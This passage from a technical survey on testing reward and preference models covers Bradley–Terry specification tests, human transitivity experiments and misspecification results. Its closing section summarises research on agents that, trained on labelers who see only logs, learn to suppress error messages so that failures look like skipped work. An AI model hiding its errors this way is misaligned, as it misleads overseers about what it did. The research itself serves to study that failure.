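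The null hypothesis is that one set of dollar values, with a free value for each item, reproduces the average answer to every question. It also assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. The statistic is the smallest root-mean-square error that any such set achieves:

$$T=\min_U\left(\frac1Q\sum_{c=1}^{Q}\big(\bar Y_c-m_c(U)\big)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is the average answer to question $c$, $m_c(U)$ is the answer that the values $U$ imply, and $Q$ is the number of questions. A bootstrap that resamples the answers to each question shows how large $T$ would be from random variation alone.

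Ford and colleagues ran nine tests on each of six models, using three user descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. After a correction for multiple testing, five models failed all nine tests and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The average error was 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels, so it probably failed fewer tests because its answers varied more between calls, not because it was more consistent.

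Two further checks located the problem. The first is the cycle condition in dollars, which requires a direct comparison of two offers to equal the sum of the comparisons along a path between them. Depending on the model, it failed in 6–69% of cases. The second compares the two types of question, as in the flight example, and failed in 42–88% of cases. In 2–13% of cases, the two types clearly favoured different offers, so a system that relied on such answers could recommend a different hotel depending on which type of question it used.

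The findings matter for developers who use language models to write preference labels, although those labels are usually choices rather than dollar amounts. The findings do not show that language models are less consistent than people, whose stated prices also depend on how the question is asked. Ford and colleagues suggest asking both the same questions.

### A wrong curve or no single reward

When a test rejects Bradley–Terry, the logistic link function may be wrong, or there may be no single reward function behind the choices. The first problem is often much less serious. Suppose 30% of labels are coin tosses and the rest follow Bradley–Terry. If A beats B in 70% of choices and B beats C in 70%, A will beat C in about 80%, while Bradley–Terry requires 84.5%. A single reward function still lies behind the labels, but the link function levels off at 85% instead of 100%. Detecting the difference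 with 80% power would take roughly 1,300 labels per pair.

The simplest way to separate the two problems is to drop the logistic assumption and run the earlier test of all single-reward models with an increasing link. A share of 80% for A over C passes this test, and a share of 60% fails. However, the test needs more data than the Bradley–Terry test. With 50 labels per pair and shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, the p-value is 0.014 for Bradley–Terry but 0.11 for all single-reward models. A researcher with these data can reject the logistic curve but can't yet say whether another curve would work.

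Testing a few specific curves is less informative. The normal curve fitted the Arena votes on 21 models about as badly as the logistic one, but the two curves are so similar that this is little evidence about others. It is more informative that votes between near-copies were more decisive than expected. If pairs with the same score gap produce different vote shares depending on how alike the models are, no single curve can convert gaps into shares.

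The fitted rewards don't show whether the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores as the rewards whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. These rewards exist whether or not the model is true. In the three-response example, the fit spreads the cycle sum of 1.29 equally over the three pairs, and the resulting rewards look like those from any other dataset.

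A researcher who can make one option more attractive by known amounts can directly learn the shape of the curve relating score differences to choice probabilities. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, show that such a variable identifies each item's score up to scale without assuming a particular noise distribution. The variable must be continuous, vary widely enough and be unrelated to the noise. Their method assumes that a single score exists, but the same idea can be used to test that assumption.

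Suppose labelers choose between answers with stated waiting times, and each second of waiting lowers an answer's reward by the same amount. A beats B in 60% of choices when the waits are equal, in 70% when B takes one second longer, and in 80% when B takes two seconds longer. D beats E in 70% of choices when the waits are equal, so D's lead in reward over E is worth one second more than A's lead over B. If E takes one second longer, D must therefore win 80% of the time, whatever increasing curve converts reward differences into choice probabilities. If D wins only 72%, and the difference is too large to be chance, no such curve can make the model fit. Either there is no common reward function or waiting matters more for some answers than for others.

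## What tests on human judgments have found

Laboratory studies provide strong evidence against the idea that one reward function describes a whole group of people. Most individuals' repeated choices fit a mixture of rankings, although researchers disagree about a minority who may choose in stable cycles. Evidence about the people who label language-model responses is much weaker, because most studies of them report only how often answers conflict, and answers can conflict for several different reasons.

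### Four reasons why answers conflict

*Testing Transitivity* lists four possible explanations for an apparent cycle: random error, changing preferences, differences between people and truly intransitive behaviour. All four can produce the same raw rate of conflict, so a researcher can tell them apart only by asking the same people again.

Random errors rarely produce the same circle of preferences twice. Suppose a labeler ranks three responses ABC but presses the wrong button on 10% of questions. When asked about all three pairs, that labeler will answer in a circle (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) 9% of the time. The labeler will also give a different answer to a repeated question 18% of the time. If the researcher asks about all three pairs twice, the same circle will appear both times in only about 0.7% of cases.

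Differences between people appear as stable disagreement, which a researcher can see only with repeated answers and a record of who gave them.

Preferences can also change over time or with the wording of a question. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest to that day's classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so over the term her choices form a cycle in which she picks each place over the next two-thirds of the time. Pooling the labels of three people who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB produces the same cycle. On any one day she has a consistent ranking, which asking about all three pairs that day would reveal.

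Someone with a systematic cycle would give the same circular answers twice in one sitting, and again a week later. A study can distinguish this from the other explanations only if it collects one person's answers on all three pairs, with repeats within and across sessions.

### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce systematic cycles in people's preferences. His experiment used five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from \$28.00 to \$22.40 in 2007 dollars. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will take the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but may take the better odds when comparing the two extremes, which would make their preferences cyclic.

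Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose answers showed this pattern. The eight chose a gamble from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky tested the null hypothesis of weak stochastic transitivity and reported that five of the eight violated it significantly.

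In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in the statistical test and found only one significant violation. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used more accurate methods and found three. Even correctly rejecting weak transitivity would not show that anyone had a cyclic preference, since the professor's choices violate it too.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether each student's choices fitted a mixture of rankings. Six of the eight students had choice shares outside the set that such a mixture permits, but most of these violations were small. The p-value was 0.01 for one student, 0.05 for another and at least 0.20 for the rest.

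They also ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose between pairs of gambles from three sets. One set updated Tversky's gambles, another had money gambles with equal average payoffs, and the third had gambles for gift certificates. Each student chose from each pair 20 times. Only two of the 54 tests rejected a mixture of rankings at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. They also found four significant violations in 107 pooled data sets from other studies, again no more than expected by chance. Pooled data are less informative, though, because individuals' cycles can cancel out.

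However, both rejections in the experiment came from the same student, whose p-value was below 0.01 on each set of money gambles. If everyone's choices came from a mixture of rankings, the chance of finding such a student among 18 would be about 0.2%. The experiment therefore suggests that people who violate the model are uncommon but probably do exist.

The test could also have missed milder cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues report an average power of 76.6%, estimated by drawing 1,000 sets of choice shares at random from outside the permitted set. Many of these are much further from a mixture of rankings than a real person's choices are likely to be. For the earlier cyclic shares of 80%, 70% and 70%, a simple test with 20 answers per pair detects the cycle only about a third of the time.

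Counting circular triples would have been misleading. Each student's 20 rounds of answers on a set of gambles contain 200 triples. The student who failed the test had 29 circular triples in one set and 46 in the other. Another student had 55 and passed easily, with a p-value of 0.48. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce 50 on average, and coin tosses fit a mixture of rankings perfectly.

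### A minority with stable cycles

Ranyard and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion from Tversky's data and four replications, including the experiment just described. The five studies recruited 116 people, 90 of whom have data on the main task. For each person, the researchers compared transitive models with models that can produce cycles, in which people weigh the difference in odds against the difference in prizes.

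For 27 of the 90 people, the best-supported model implied choice shares that no mixture of rankings can produce. Tversky and one other team had selected people who seemed prone to cycles, but the same was still true of 20 of the 77 people whom nobody had screened. The results varied widely between studies, from 11 of 30 people in one replication to 1 of 18 in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. *Risky decision making* also cites several failed attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

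The strongest evidence against random error is that people's violations of weak transitivity can be predicted from a separate set of their choices. Ranyard and colleagues used such choices to predict who would violate weak transitivity in the main task. The best-supported model implied a violation for 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but for only 5 of the other 31. Random errors would not be predictable in this way, but a stable mixture of rankings would be, so the result does not by itself establish that anyone's preferences are cyclic at a given moment.

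The two teams disagree partly because they used different standards. Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the data, allowing for sampling error. With 20 answers per pair, a fair amount of cycling can pass this test. Ranyard and colleagues asked which model predicts the choices best, using a Bayesian comparison that favors models whose predictions are narrow and correct. A model that allows every mixture of rankings makes very broad predictions, so it can lose this comparison even when it fits the data. A more specific model of how rankings change might have done better.

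A labeler could behave like Tversky's students. Five responses might each be slightly less accurate and slightly better written than the one before. A labeler who overlooks small differences in accuracy would prefer the better-written response in each neighbouring pair, but would choose the most accurate response over the least accurate one. Tversky designed his gambles to provoke this behaviour, so it is probably less common in ordinary feedback.

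### Snacks and distorted images

Si reanalysed two experiments that were not designed to produce cycles. In one, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, online workers saw a reference image and judged which of two distorted versions looked more like it. The image data contain 4,800 pairs with 40 answers each. They are a useful stand-in for AI feedback because the original researchers had used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a single score to each image.

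The table shows how often the observed shares violated each model, among all possible sets of three or five options.

| Choice model | Snacks, sets of three | Snacks, sets of five | Images, sets of three | Images, sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
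| Random utility | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Random utility fits almost all the human choices tested, even though it is a restrictive model. Only 4.8% of randomly generated choice shares over five options would fit it, compared with 11.7% for weak transitivity.

These percentages make no allowance for sampling error, so the first row is weaker evidence against a single reward function than it looks. If everyone liked all the snacks equally and chose by tossing a coin, about 75% of triples would violate strong transitivity by chance. Even the earlier example of KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks is less clear than it seems, because people chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks only 18 times out of 31. If most people in the wider population prefer Fruit Snacks to M&M's, a single reward function fits. A fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 31 tosses about 24% of the time, so a cautious test would not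 reject a single reward function.

A separate task, in which the same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times, provides much better evidence. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. A likelihood ratio test rejected the hypothesis that everyone's preferences point the same way (p < 0.001). A single reward function with independent noise cannot explain these answers. Some people may have remembered and repeated their earlier choices, but that would not explain why different people repeated opposite ones.

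Si ran a formal test of random utility on the image data, using half of the answers to find sets of images that violated the model and the other half to test those sets. The test rejected the model for 1 set of three images, 13 sets of four and 66 sets of five, which is close to what chance would produce. In the full data, about 22 sets of three, 220 sets of four and 1,200 sets of five violate the model. If the first half of the answers yielded similar numbers of sets, a test at the 5% level would falsely reject the model for about 1, 11 and 60 of them.

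The image results are therefore compatible with random utility, but each half had only about 20 answers per pair, so the test could easily have missed moderate violations. The public data also have no labeler identifiers, so the variation could come from people seeing the images differently, making mistakes, or both.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

For AI feedback, the closest thing to a repeat experiment is Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of two datasets. In PRISM, people rated language models' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-embedding model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

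| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median labeler's rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

The overall and median rates for PRISM differ so much that a minority of fairly consistent labelers must have supplied most of the similar pairs. The median better describes a typical labeler, though it may be based on very few pairs per person.

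The threshold also makes the overall rates hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a labeler's ratings. If those differences are normally distributed around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, however consistent the labelers are. The size of a typical difference, about 15 points on a 100-point scale, is more informative.

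The PluriHarms figure also includes pairs of prompts that differ in how harmful they really are. For the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to wording. But nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how much the ratings would have varied with the wording unchanged.

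PRISM contains exact repeats, where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers concluded that the labeler had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Since they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the cases can't be used to estimate how often repeated ratings differ. PRISM participants also rated responses alongside others, so the same greeting might have scored higher next to a poor alternative than next to a good one.

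Some evidence suggests that the inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the labelers gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Part of this may be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Unlike most feedback datasets, these data can separate variation within one person from differences between people, but not careless answers from changes of mind. They also do not test whether a reward function exists, because one reward function with enough noise could produce all of these differences.

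### Cycles in judgments of long answers

LFQA-HP-1M contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for the language models they used as judges. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each comparison, they asked the model three times and took the majority answer.

Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples, or in 50% if the researcher leaves out triples in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. All three models produced fewer cycles than chance, and GPT-4o produced far fewer. Some of the cycles may come from the order in which the answers were shown. When the researchers swapped the two answers, Llama-4's and Gemini's agreement with human labels fell by about 2 percentage points, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

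The models agreed with the human labels only 68–69% of the time, so their cycle rates are a poor guide to how often people's choices form cycles. Chawla and colleagues' evidence for mixtures of orderings calls for the same caution, because it also comes from language models' choices. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the researchers built the cycles themselves from ratings of responses on several dimensions, such as honesty and helpfulness. In each cycle, A beats B on one dimension, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. Reward models can learn such cycles, but the experiment does not show that any labeler would choose that way.

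### What each dataset can separate

| Data | Repeated questions to one person | Closed triangle from one person | Formal test | What the data can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, Regenwetter and colleagues | 20 times per pair | Yes | Mixture of rankings for each person | Strong cycles from error or changing rankings |
| Snack pairs, Si | No | Yes, once | None needed, since the shares fit random utility | Nothing when pooled |
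| Snacks against one bar, Si | 10 times | No | Everyone's preferences point the same way | Differences between people from random error |
| Images, Si | No public identifiers | No public identifiers | Random utility for pooled shares | Nothing about individuals |
| PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues | By accident | No | None | Variation within one person from differences between people |
| PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues | Only with new wording | No | None | Variation within one person from differences between people |
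| Human labels in LFQA-HP-1M | No identifiers used | No | None | Nothing |

The gamble experiments come closest to separating all four causes, but they cannot easily distinguish random error from changing rankings. A person who always ranks the options ABC but errs on 10% of answers produces choice shares that a mixture of rankings also fits. The 20 repeats could help if researchers compared answers given within the same session with answers given in different sessions.

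Researchers have run formal tests on AI feedback, but not at the level of individual responses, which is where a reward model assigns scores. The tests on Chatbot Arena votes rejected Bradley–Terry for scores assigned to whole language models. Ford and colleagues' audit of dollar valuations tested language models' answers, and the British spending data concern households. None of these studies tested whether rewards for individual responses can explain repeated human choices between every pair in a set of three responses.

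Common ways of cleaning feedback data make such a test harder. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained their reward models on a selected 26 million. In the large automated stage of cleaning, they used a Bradley–Terry reward model to help decide which labels to keep unchanged and which to send to language models for relabeling. The trained models scored very well on standard benchmarks. But this process is more likely to keep labels that agree with a Bradley–Terry model, so the cleaned data will tend to fit Bradley–Terry better than people's original choices did.

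## Wrong models that pass the tests

A choice model can pass every test described so far and still be wrong about how people made their choices. Sometimes the sample is too small to reveal the error, but the problem remains even with unlimited data, because different accounts of how people choose can imply exactly the same choice shares. The earlier shares of 60%, 70% and 77.8% fit Bradley–Terry with rewards of 1.25 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C. They fit just as well if the true rewards are −1.25, −0.85 and 0 and labelers tend to pick whichever response they like less, though nobody believes labelers choose this way.

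### Rewards and decision procedures

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this observation. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ in every situation looks for pairs $(p, R)$ that satisfy $p(R)=\pi$.

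The theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. In Manski's terms, the assumption that a person has some reward function and some way of acting on it is non-refutable.

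The support worker from the earlier example asks a clarifying question, which is worth 9, instead of answering at once, which is worth 5. At least four accounts fit this behaviour:

| Account | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the best course of action | Asking is worth 9, answering 5 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the worst course of action | Asking is worth −9, answering −5 |
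| No preferences | Always asks, whatever the rewards | Everything is worth 0 |
| Tailor-made reward | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the worker does, 0 for anything else |

The anti-rational account fits the choices because two minus signs cancel. If $-p$ is the planner that responds to any reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$.

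This ambiguity matters if a system has to act on the worker's behalf. Asking the question loses 0 under the rational account and 4 under the anti-rational one, and answering at once reverses these losses. Choosing between them by coin toss loses 2 on average under both accounts. Any policy's average losses under the two accounts add up to 4, so no policy can guarantee an average loss below 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

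### Simplicity does not select the right account

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, and one might hope that this would eliminate the strange accounts in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Write $K(p,R)$ for the complexity of a planner and reward function together, and $p_\pi$ for the planner that always produces $\pi$. For every pair that fits the behaviour,

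$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2 .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because a program that produces $p$ and $R$ needs only a short addition, of length $c_2$, to apply one to the other and produce $\pi$. The left-hand inequality holds because a program that produces $\pi$ needs only a short addition, of length $c_1$, to specify a planner that always returns $\pi$ and a reward that is zero everywhere. The account without preferences is therefore almost as simple as the simplest account that fits. The same argument applies to the tailor-made reward. A true account and its anti-rational counterpart are also about equally simple, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

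A realistic account of a person is probably much more complex than these. The paper discusses an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account has to specify the size of every such bias. The account without preferences needs none of this detail, because nothing counts as a mistake under it. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples instead of a proof.

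Complexity also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the realistic account as the single character 0, so the result applies only to languages in which the additions above are short, as they are in ordinary ones. The result also concerns the combined simplicity of the planner and reward function. A developer who has already chosen a planner, such as picking the better response with logistic noise, can still prefer simple reward functions, but the planner is then assumed rather than inferred from the data.

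### New environments, other evidence and assumptions about people

Choices in a second environment can distinguish reward functions that differ by potential shaping, as the support worker's new channel showed. But a rational person and an anti-rational one with the opposite rewards behave alike in every environment, so the extra choices cannot tell them apart. One can also treat a person's behaviour across all environments as a single large policy, to which the theorem applies directly.

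Another reply is that people provide evidence beyond their choices when they explain their decisions, regret some of them and correct each other. But speech is also behaviour, so it helps only if we assume that people usually report their preferences truthfully. Self-reports can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

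The remaining reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann recommend, is to make assumptions about people. They call these normative assumptions because they specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Even the very weak assumption that labelers pick the response they consider better more than half the time excludes the anti-rational account, because the negative rewards no longer fit.

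Most practical ambiguities are milder and harder to resolve. Suppose the log-odds that labelers pick a response rise by 0.4 for every extra paragraph, and their choices otherwise follow Bradley–Terry. They may value the extra detail or mistake length for quality. The choice shares are the same in both cases and pass every test, but a developer would want to reward length only if labelers value it. Giving some labelers more time, or warning them about the bias, would help. The developer would then have to assume that the more careful judgments are closer to what people want, which is plausible but can't be established from the choices.

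Researchers have also tried to estimate the planner from data. Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. Others design the planner to include known biases, such as discounting the near future too steeply. This can reduce errors in the inferred rewards but is unlikely to remove them all.

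### Robustness to misspecification

If every model is somewhat wrong, a developer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that makes this question precise. Let $f$ be the model that the developer assumes, which turns a reward function into behaviour, and let $g$ be the process that really produces the behaviour. The developer observes $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function, and finds some $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$. Write $R_1\sim R_2$ if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if:

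1. whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, it follows that $R_1\sim R_2$;
2. $f$ can produce every behaviour that $g$ can produce;
3. whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, it follows that $R_1\sim R_2$;
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Condition 1, the main one, requires that any reward function the developer infers rank policies correctly. Condition 3 requires the model to give correct answers when it is true, which prevents it from being right about $g$ only by luck. Condition 4 just ensures that there is an error to be robust to.

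Condition 2 is included because an algorithm has no defined response to data that are impossible under its model. The condition also limits what a specification test can detect. The identified set under $f$ contains every reward function $R$ with $f(R)=g(R^*)$, so it is empty exactly when $f$ cannot produce the observed behaviour. If condition 2 holds, the set is never empty, and a valid test will reject the model no more often than its size allows, however much data the developer collects. The test therefore cannot detect any error that this definition counts as harmless, or the many harmful errors that also satisfy condition 2.

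For demonstrations in one environment, condition 2 is very easy to satisfy. As shown earlier, the standard noisy model, with action probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, fits any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability. That includes the behaviour of people who plan badly, misjudge the consequences of their actions or discount the future differently.

### Harmless and harmful errors

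The noisy model is robust to a wrong value of $\beta$, which sets how sharply people's choices respond to rewards. If the developer assumes a $\beta$ twice as large as the true one, every inferred reward difference is half its true size, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The scale still affects RLHF, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight $\tau$.

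If the developer only needs to identify the best policies, the noisy model is robust to much more error. Skalse and Abate prove that it identifies them correctly whenever people take the best actions more often than the others and have some chance of taking any action. A model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any error.

Errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics (what follows each action) are far more damaging, and none of the standard models is robust to them. The 2023 paper suggested that a small error would presumably still lead to a similar ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order,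 and 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. However small the error, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

The support worker shows how this can happen. The worker's discount factor is 0.9, but a developer who assumes 0.91 could infer any of these reward functions, where $k$ can be any number:

$$\text{question: } 0.91k,\qquad \text{later answer: } 9.89-k,\qquad \text{immediate answer: } 5 .$$

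With a discount factor of 0.91, $k$ cancels and asking is worth 9, so all of these functions fit the worker's behaviour exactly. With the correct factor of 0.9, asking is worth $8.9+0.01k$, because $k$ multiplies the developer's error of 0.01. If the algorithm happens to return $k=-1000$, asking is worth −1.1, and a system that plans with the correct factor will answer at once.

A similar problem arises if the reward depends on what happens next. Suppose customers reply to half of all questions, the developer thinks they reply to 51%, and the worker's behaviour shows that asking is worth 6 on average. A reward of 496 for a reply and −504 for silence fits, since $0.51\times496-0.49\times504=6$, but its average at the true reply rate is −4.

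A sensible algorithm might not choose such extreme numbers. An algorithm that preferred small rewards would choose a $k$ near zero in the discounting example, and the system would still ask. A developer who keeps using the same wrong discount factor for planning would also recover the worker's behaviour, as long as the task doesn't change. The theorems describe the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid it. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, and demonstrations in one environment may not show whether it does. The correct discount factor is hard to know because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

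The same paper proves that, for any continuous model, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order. The simplest case is a near tie, where people who slightly prefer A might pick it 50.5% of the time and people who slightly prefer B might pick A 49.5% of the time. The distance measure ignores the size of rewards, so it treats confusing these two groups as a large error, even though choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good options loses little reward.

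The table compares these errors with an earlier example in which 30% of labels were coin tosses and the rest followed Bradley–Terry.

| Error | Can the data reveal it? | Possible effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise level | No | Wrong scale, correct ranking |
| Wrong pattern of errors, with the best action still the most common | Not in one environment | Correct best policies, possibly wrong ranking of the others |
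| Slightly wrong discount factor | Not in one environment | Almost unrelated to the true reward |
| Slightly wrong dynamics | Not in one environment | Almost unrelated to the true reward |
| 30% of labels are coin tosses | Yes, with enough comparisons | Distorted gaps, correct ranking of the responses |

Rejection by a test is therefore a poor guide to whether using a wrong model does harm. With enough data, a test will reject Bradley–Terry because of the coin tosses, even though the fitted rewards still rank the responses correctly. No amount of data from one environment will reveal the discounting error. That error does not arise when labelers compare complete answers to a single prompt, because no later step follows, but it matters when developers infer rewards from how people carry out longer tasks.

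### Options that people never considered

A developer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

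The mistake is easy to detect if a person picks something that isn't on the robot's list of available options. The identified set is then empty, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should switch to a safe default behaviour. If the person picks something on the list, the choice doesn't reveal the mistake.

Inattention can even satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose each shopper notices only one of the packs on offer and buys it, and a flashy pack is three times as likely to be noticed as a plain one. Then 75% of shoppers buy the flashy pack when there is one of each. If the chance of noticing a pack is proportional to how eye-catching it is, the shares fit Bradley–Terry for every pair, and for larger menus too. The log-odds around every cycle sum to zero, but the fitted rewards are the logarithms of how eye-catching each pack is and don't measure which peanuts people prefer.

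Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of error in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a path and a robot infers how much the person dislikes lava. In most cases the error did not change the robot's behaviour much. When the robot's list of the person's options was too short or too long, but both that list and the person's actual options included the best one, the harmful and helpful cases cancelled out on average. This depended on drawing the errors symmetrically at random. Real oversights are usually systematic, so a developer can't count on this.

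In a more realistic simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at a goal. Paths that avoided the lava did not end at a goal, so the person demonstrated a long path that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered a safe path and rejected it, so it learned a badly wrong reward function. In the worst cases, the best option the person considered was the worst of those the robot assumed they had considered, and the robot inferred roughly the opposite of what the person wanted.

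### Labelers who see only part of the work

AI agents increasingly work in the background, where labelers see a summary or a log but not everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study what happens when such labelers judge the work. They assume that a labeler who sees an observation $o$ forms a belief about what happened and then compares expected values:

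$$P(o \succ o')=\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid o']\big)\Big),$$

where $G$ is the true value of the agent's work and the expectations use the labeler's beliefs. This is exactly Bradley–Terry, with the expected value of what the labeler sees in place of the reward. The choices are consistent around every cycle, so no test of Bradley–Terry on them will detect a problem.

In their main example, an agent installs software and can add a short instruction to a command that discards any error messages. The following numbers are invented. A successful installation is worth 3, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1 and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the labeler thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent skipped it and a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure. A silent log therefore seems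 to be worth −0.2. With $\beta=1$, the labeler makes these choices:

| Comparison of logs | Choice share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Success over silent | 96.1% | 3.2 |
| Silent over visible error | 69.0% | 0.8 |
| Success over visible error | 98.2% | 4.0 |

The first two log-odds add up to the third, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Now suppose that half of all installations fail. If the agent lets errors appear, the labeler values its work at $(3-1)/2=1$ on average. If it hides them, that average rises to $(3-0.2)/2=1.4$, although the true value falls to $(3-2)/2=0.5$. Training on these choices teaches the agent to hide its errors. The agent would not learn this if the labeler suspected a hidden failure behind more than half of silent logs.

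Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the log doesn't show a successful installation by default, so the labeler suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to show that it did the work by printing long, detailed logs that the labeler would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call these outcomes deceptive inflation and overjustification, and prove that at least one of them must occur if training on what labelers see leads to a worse policy than the best one. (They assume that the same events always produce the same observation.) The proof compares how good a policy looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$, with how good it is, $J$:

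$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\text{average overestimate}-\text{average underestimate}.$$

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. Labelers must therefore either overestimate its work more than the best policy's, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less. The second case is called overjustification because the agent has given up real value to make its work look better.

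A developer who knew exactly what labelers believed could correct for some of this. In simulations with four combinations of task and labeler beliefs, an algorithm that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the choices did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit all the choices while giving a huge bonus for discarding error messages when the installation succeeds, as long as it gives correspondingly less reward for success without discarding them.

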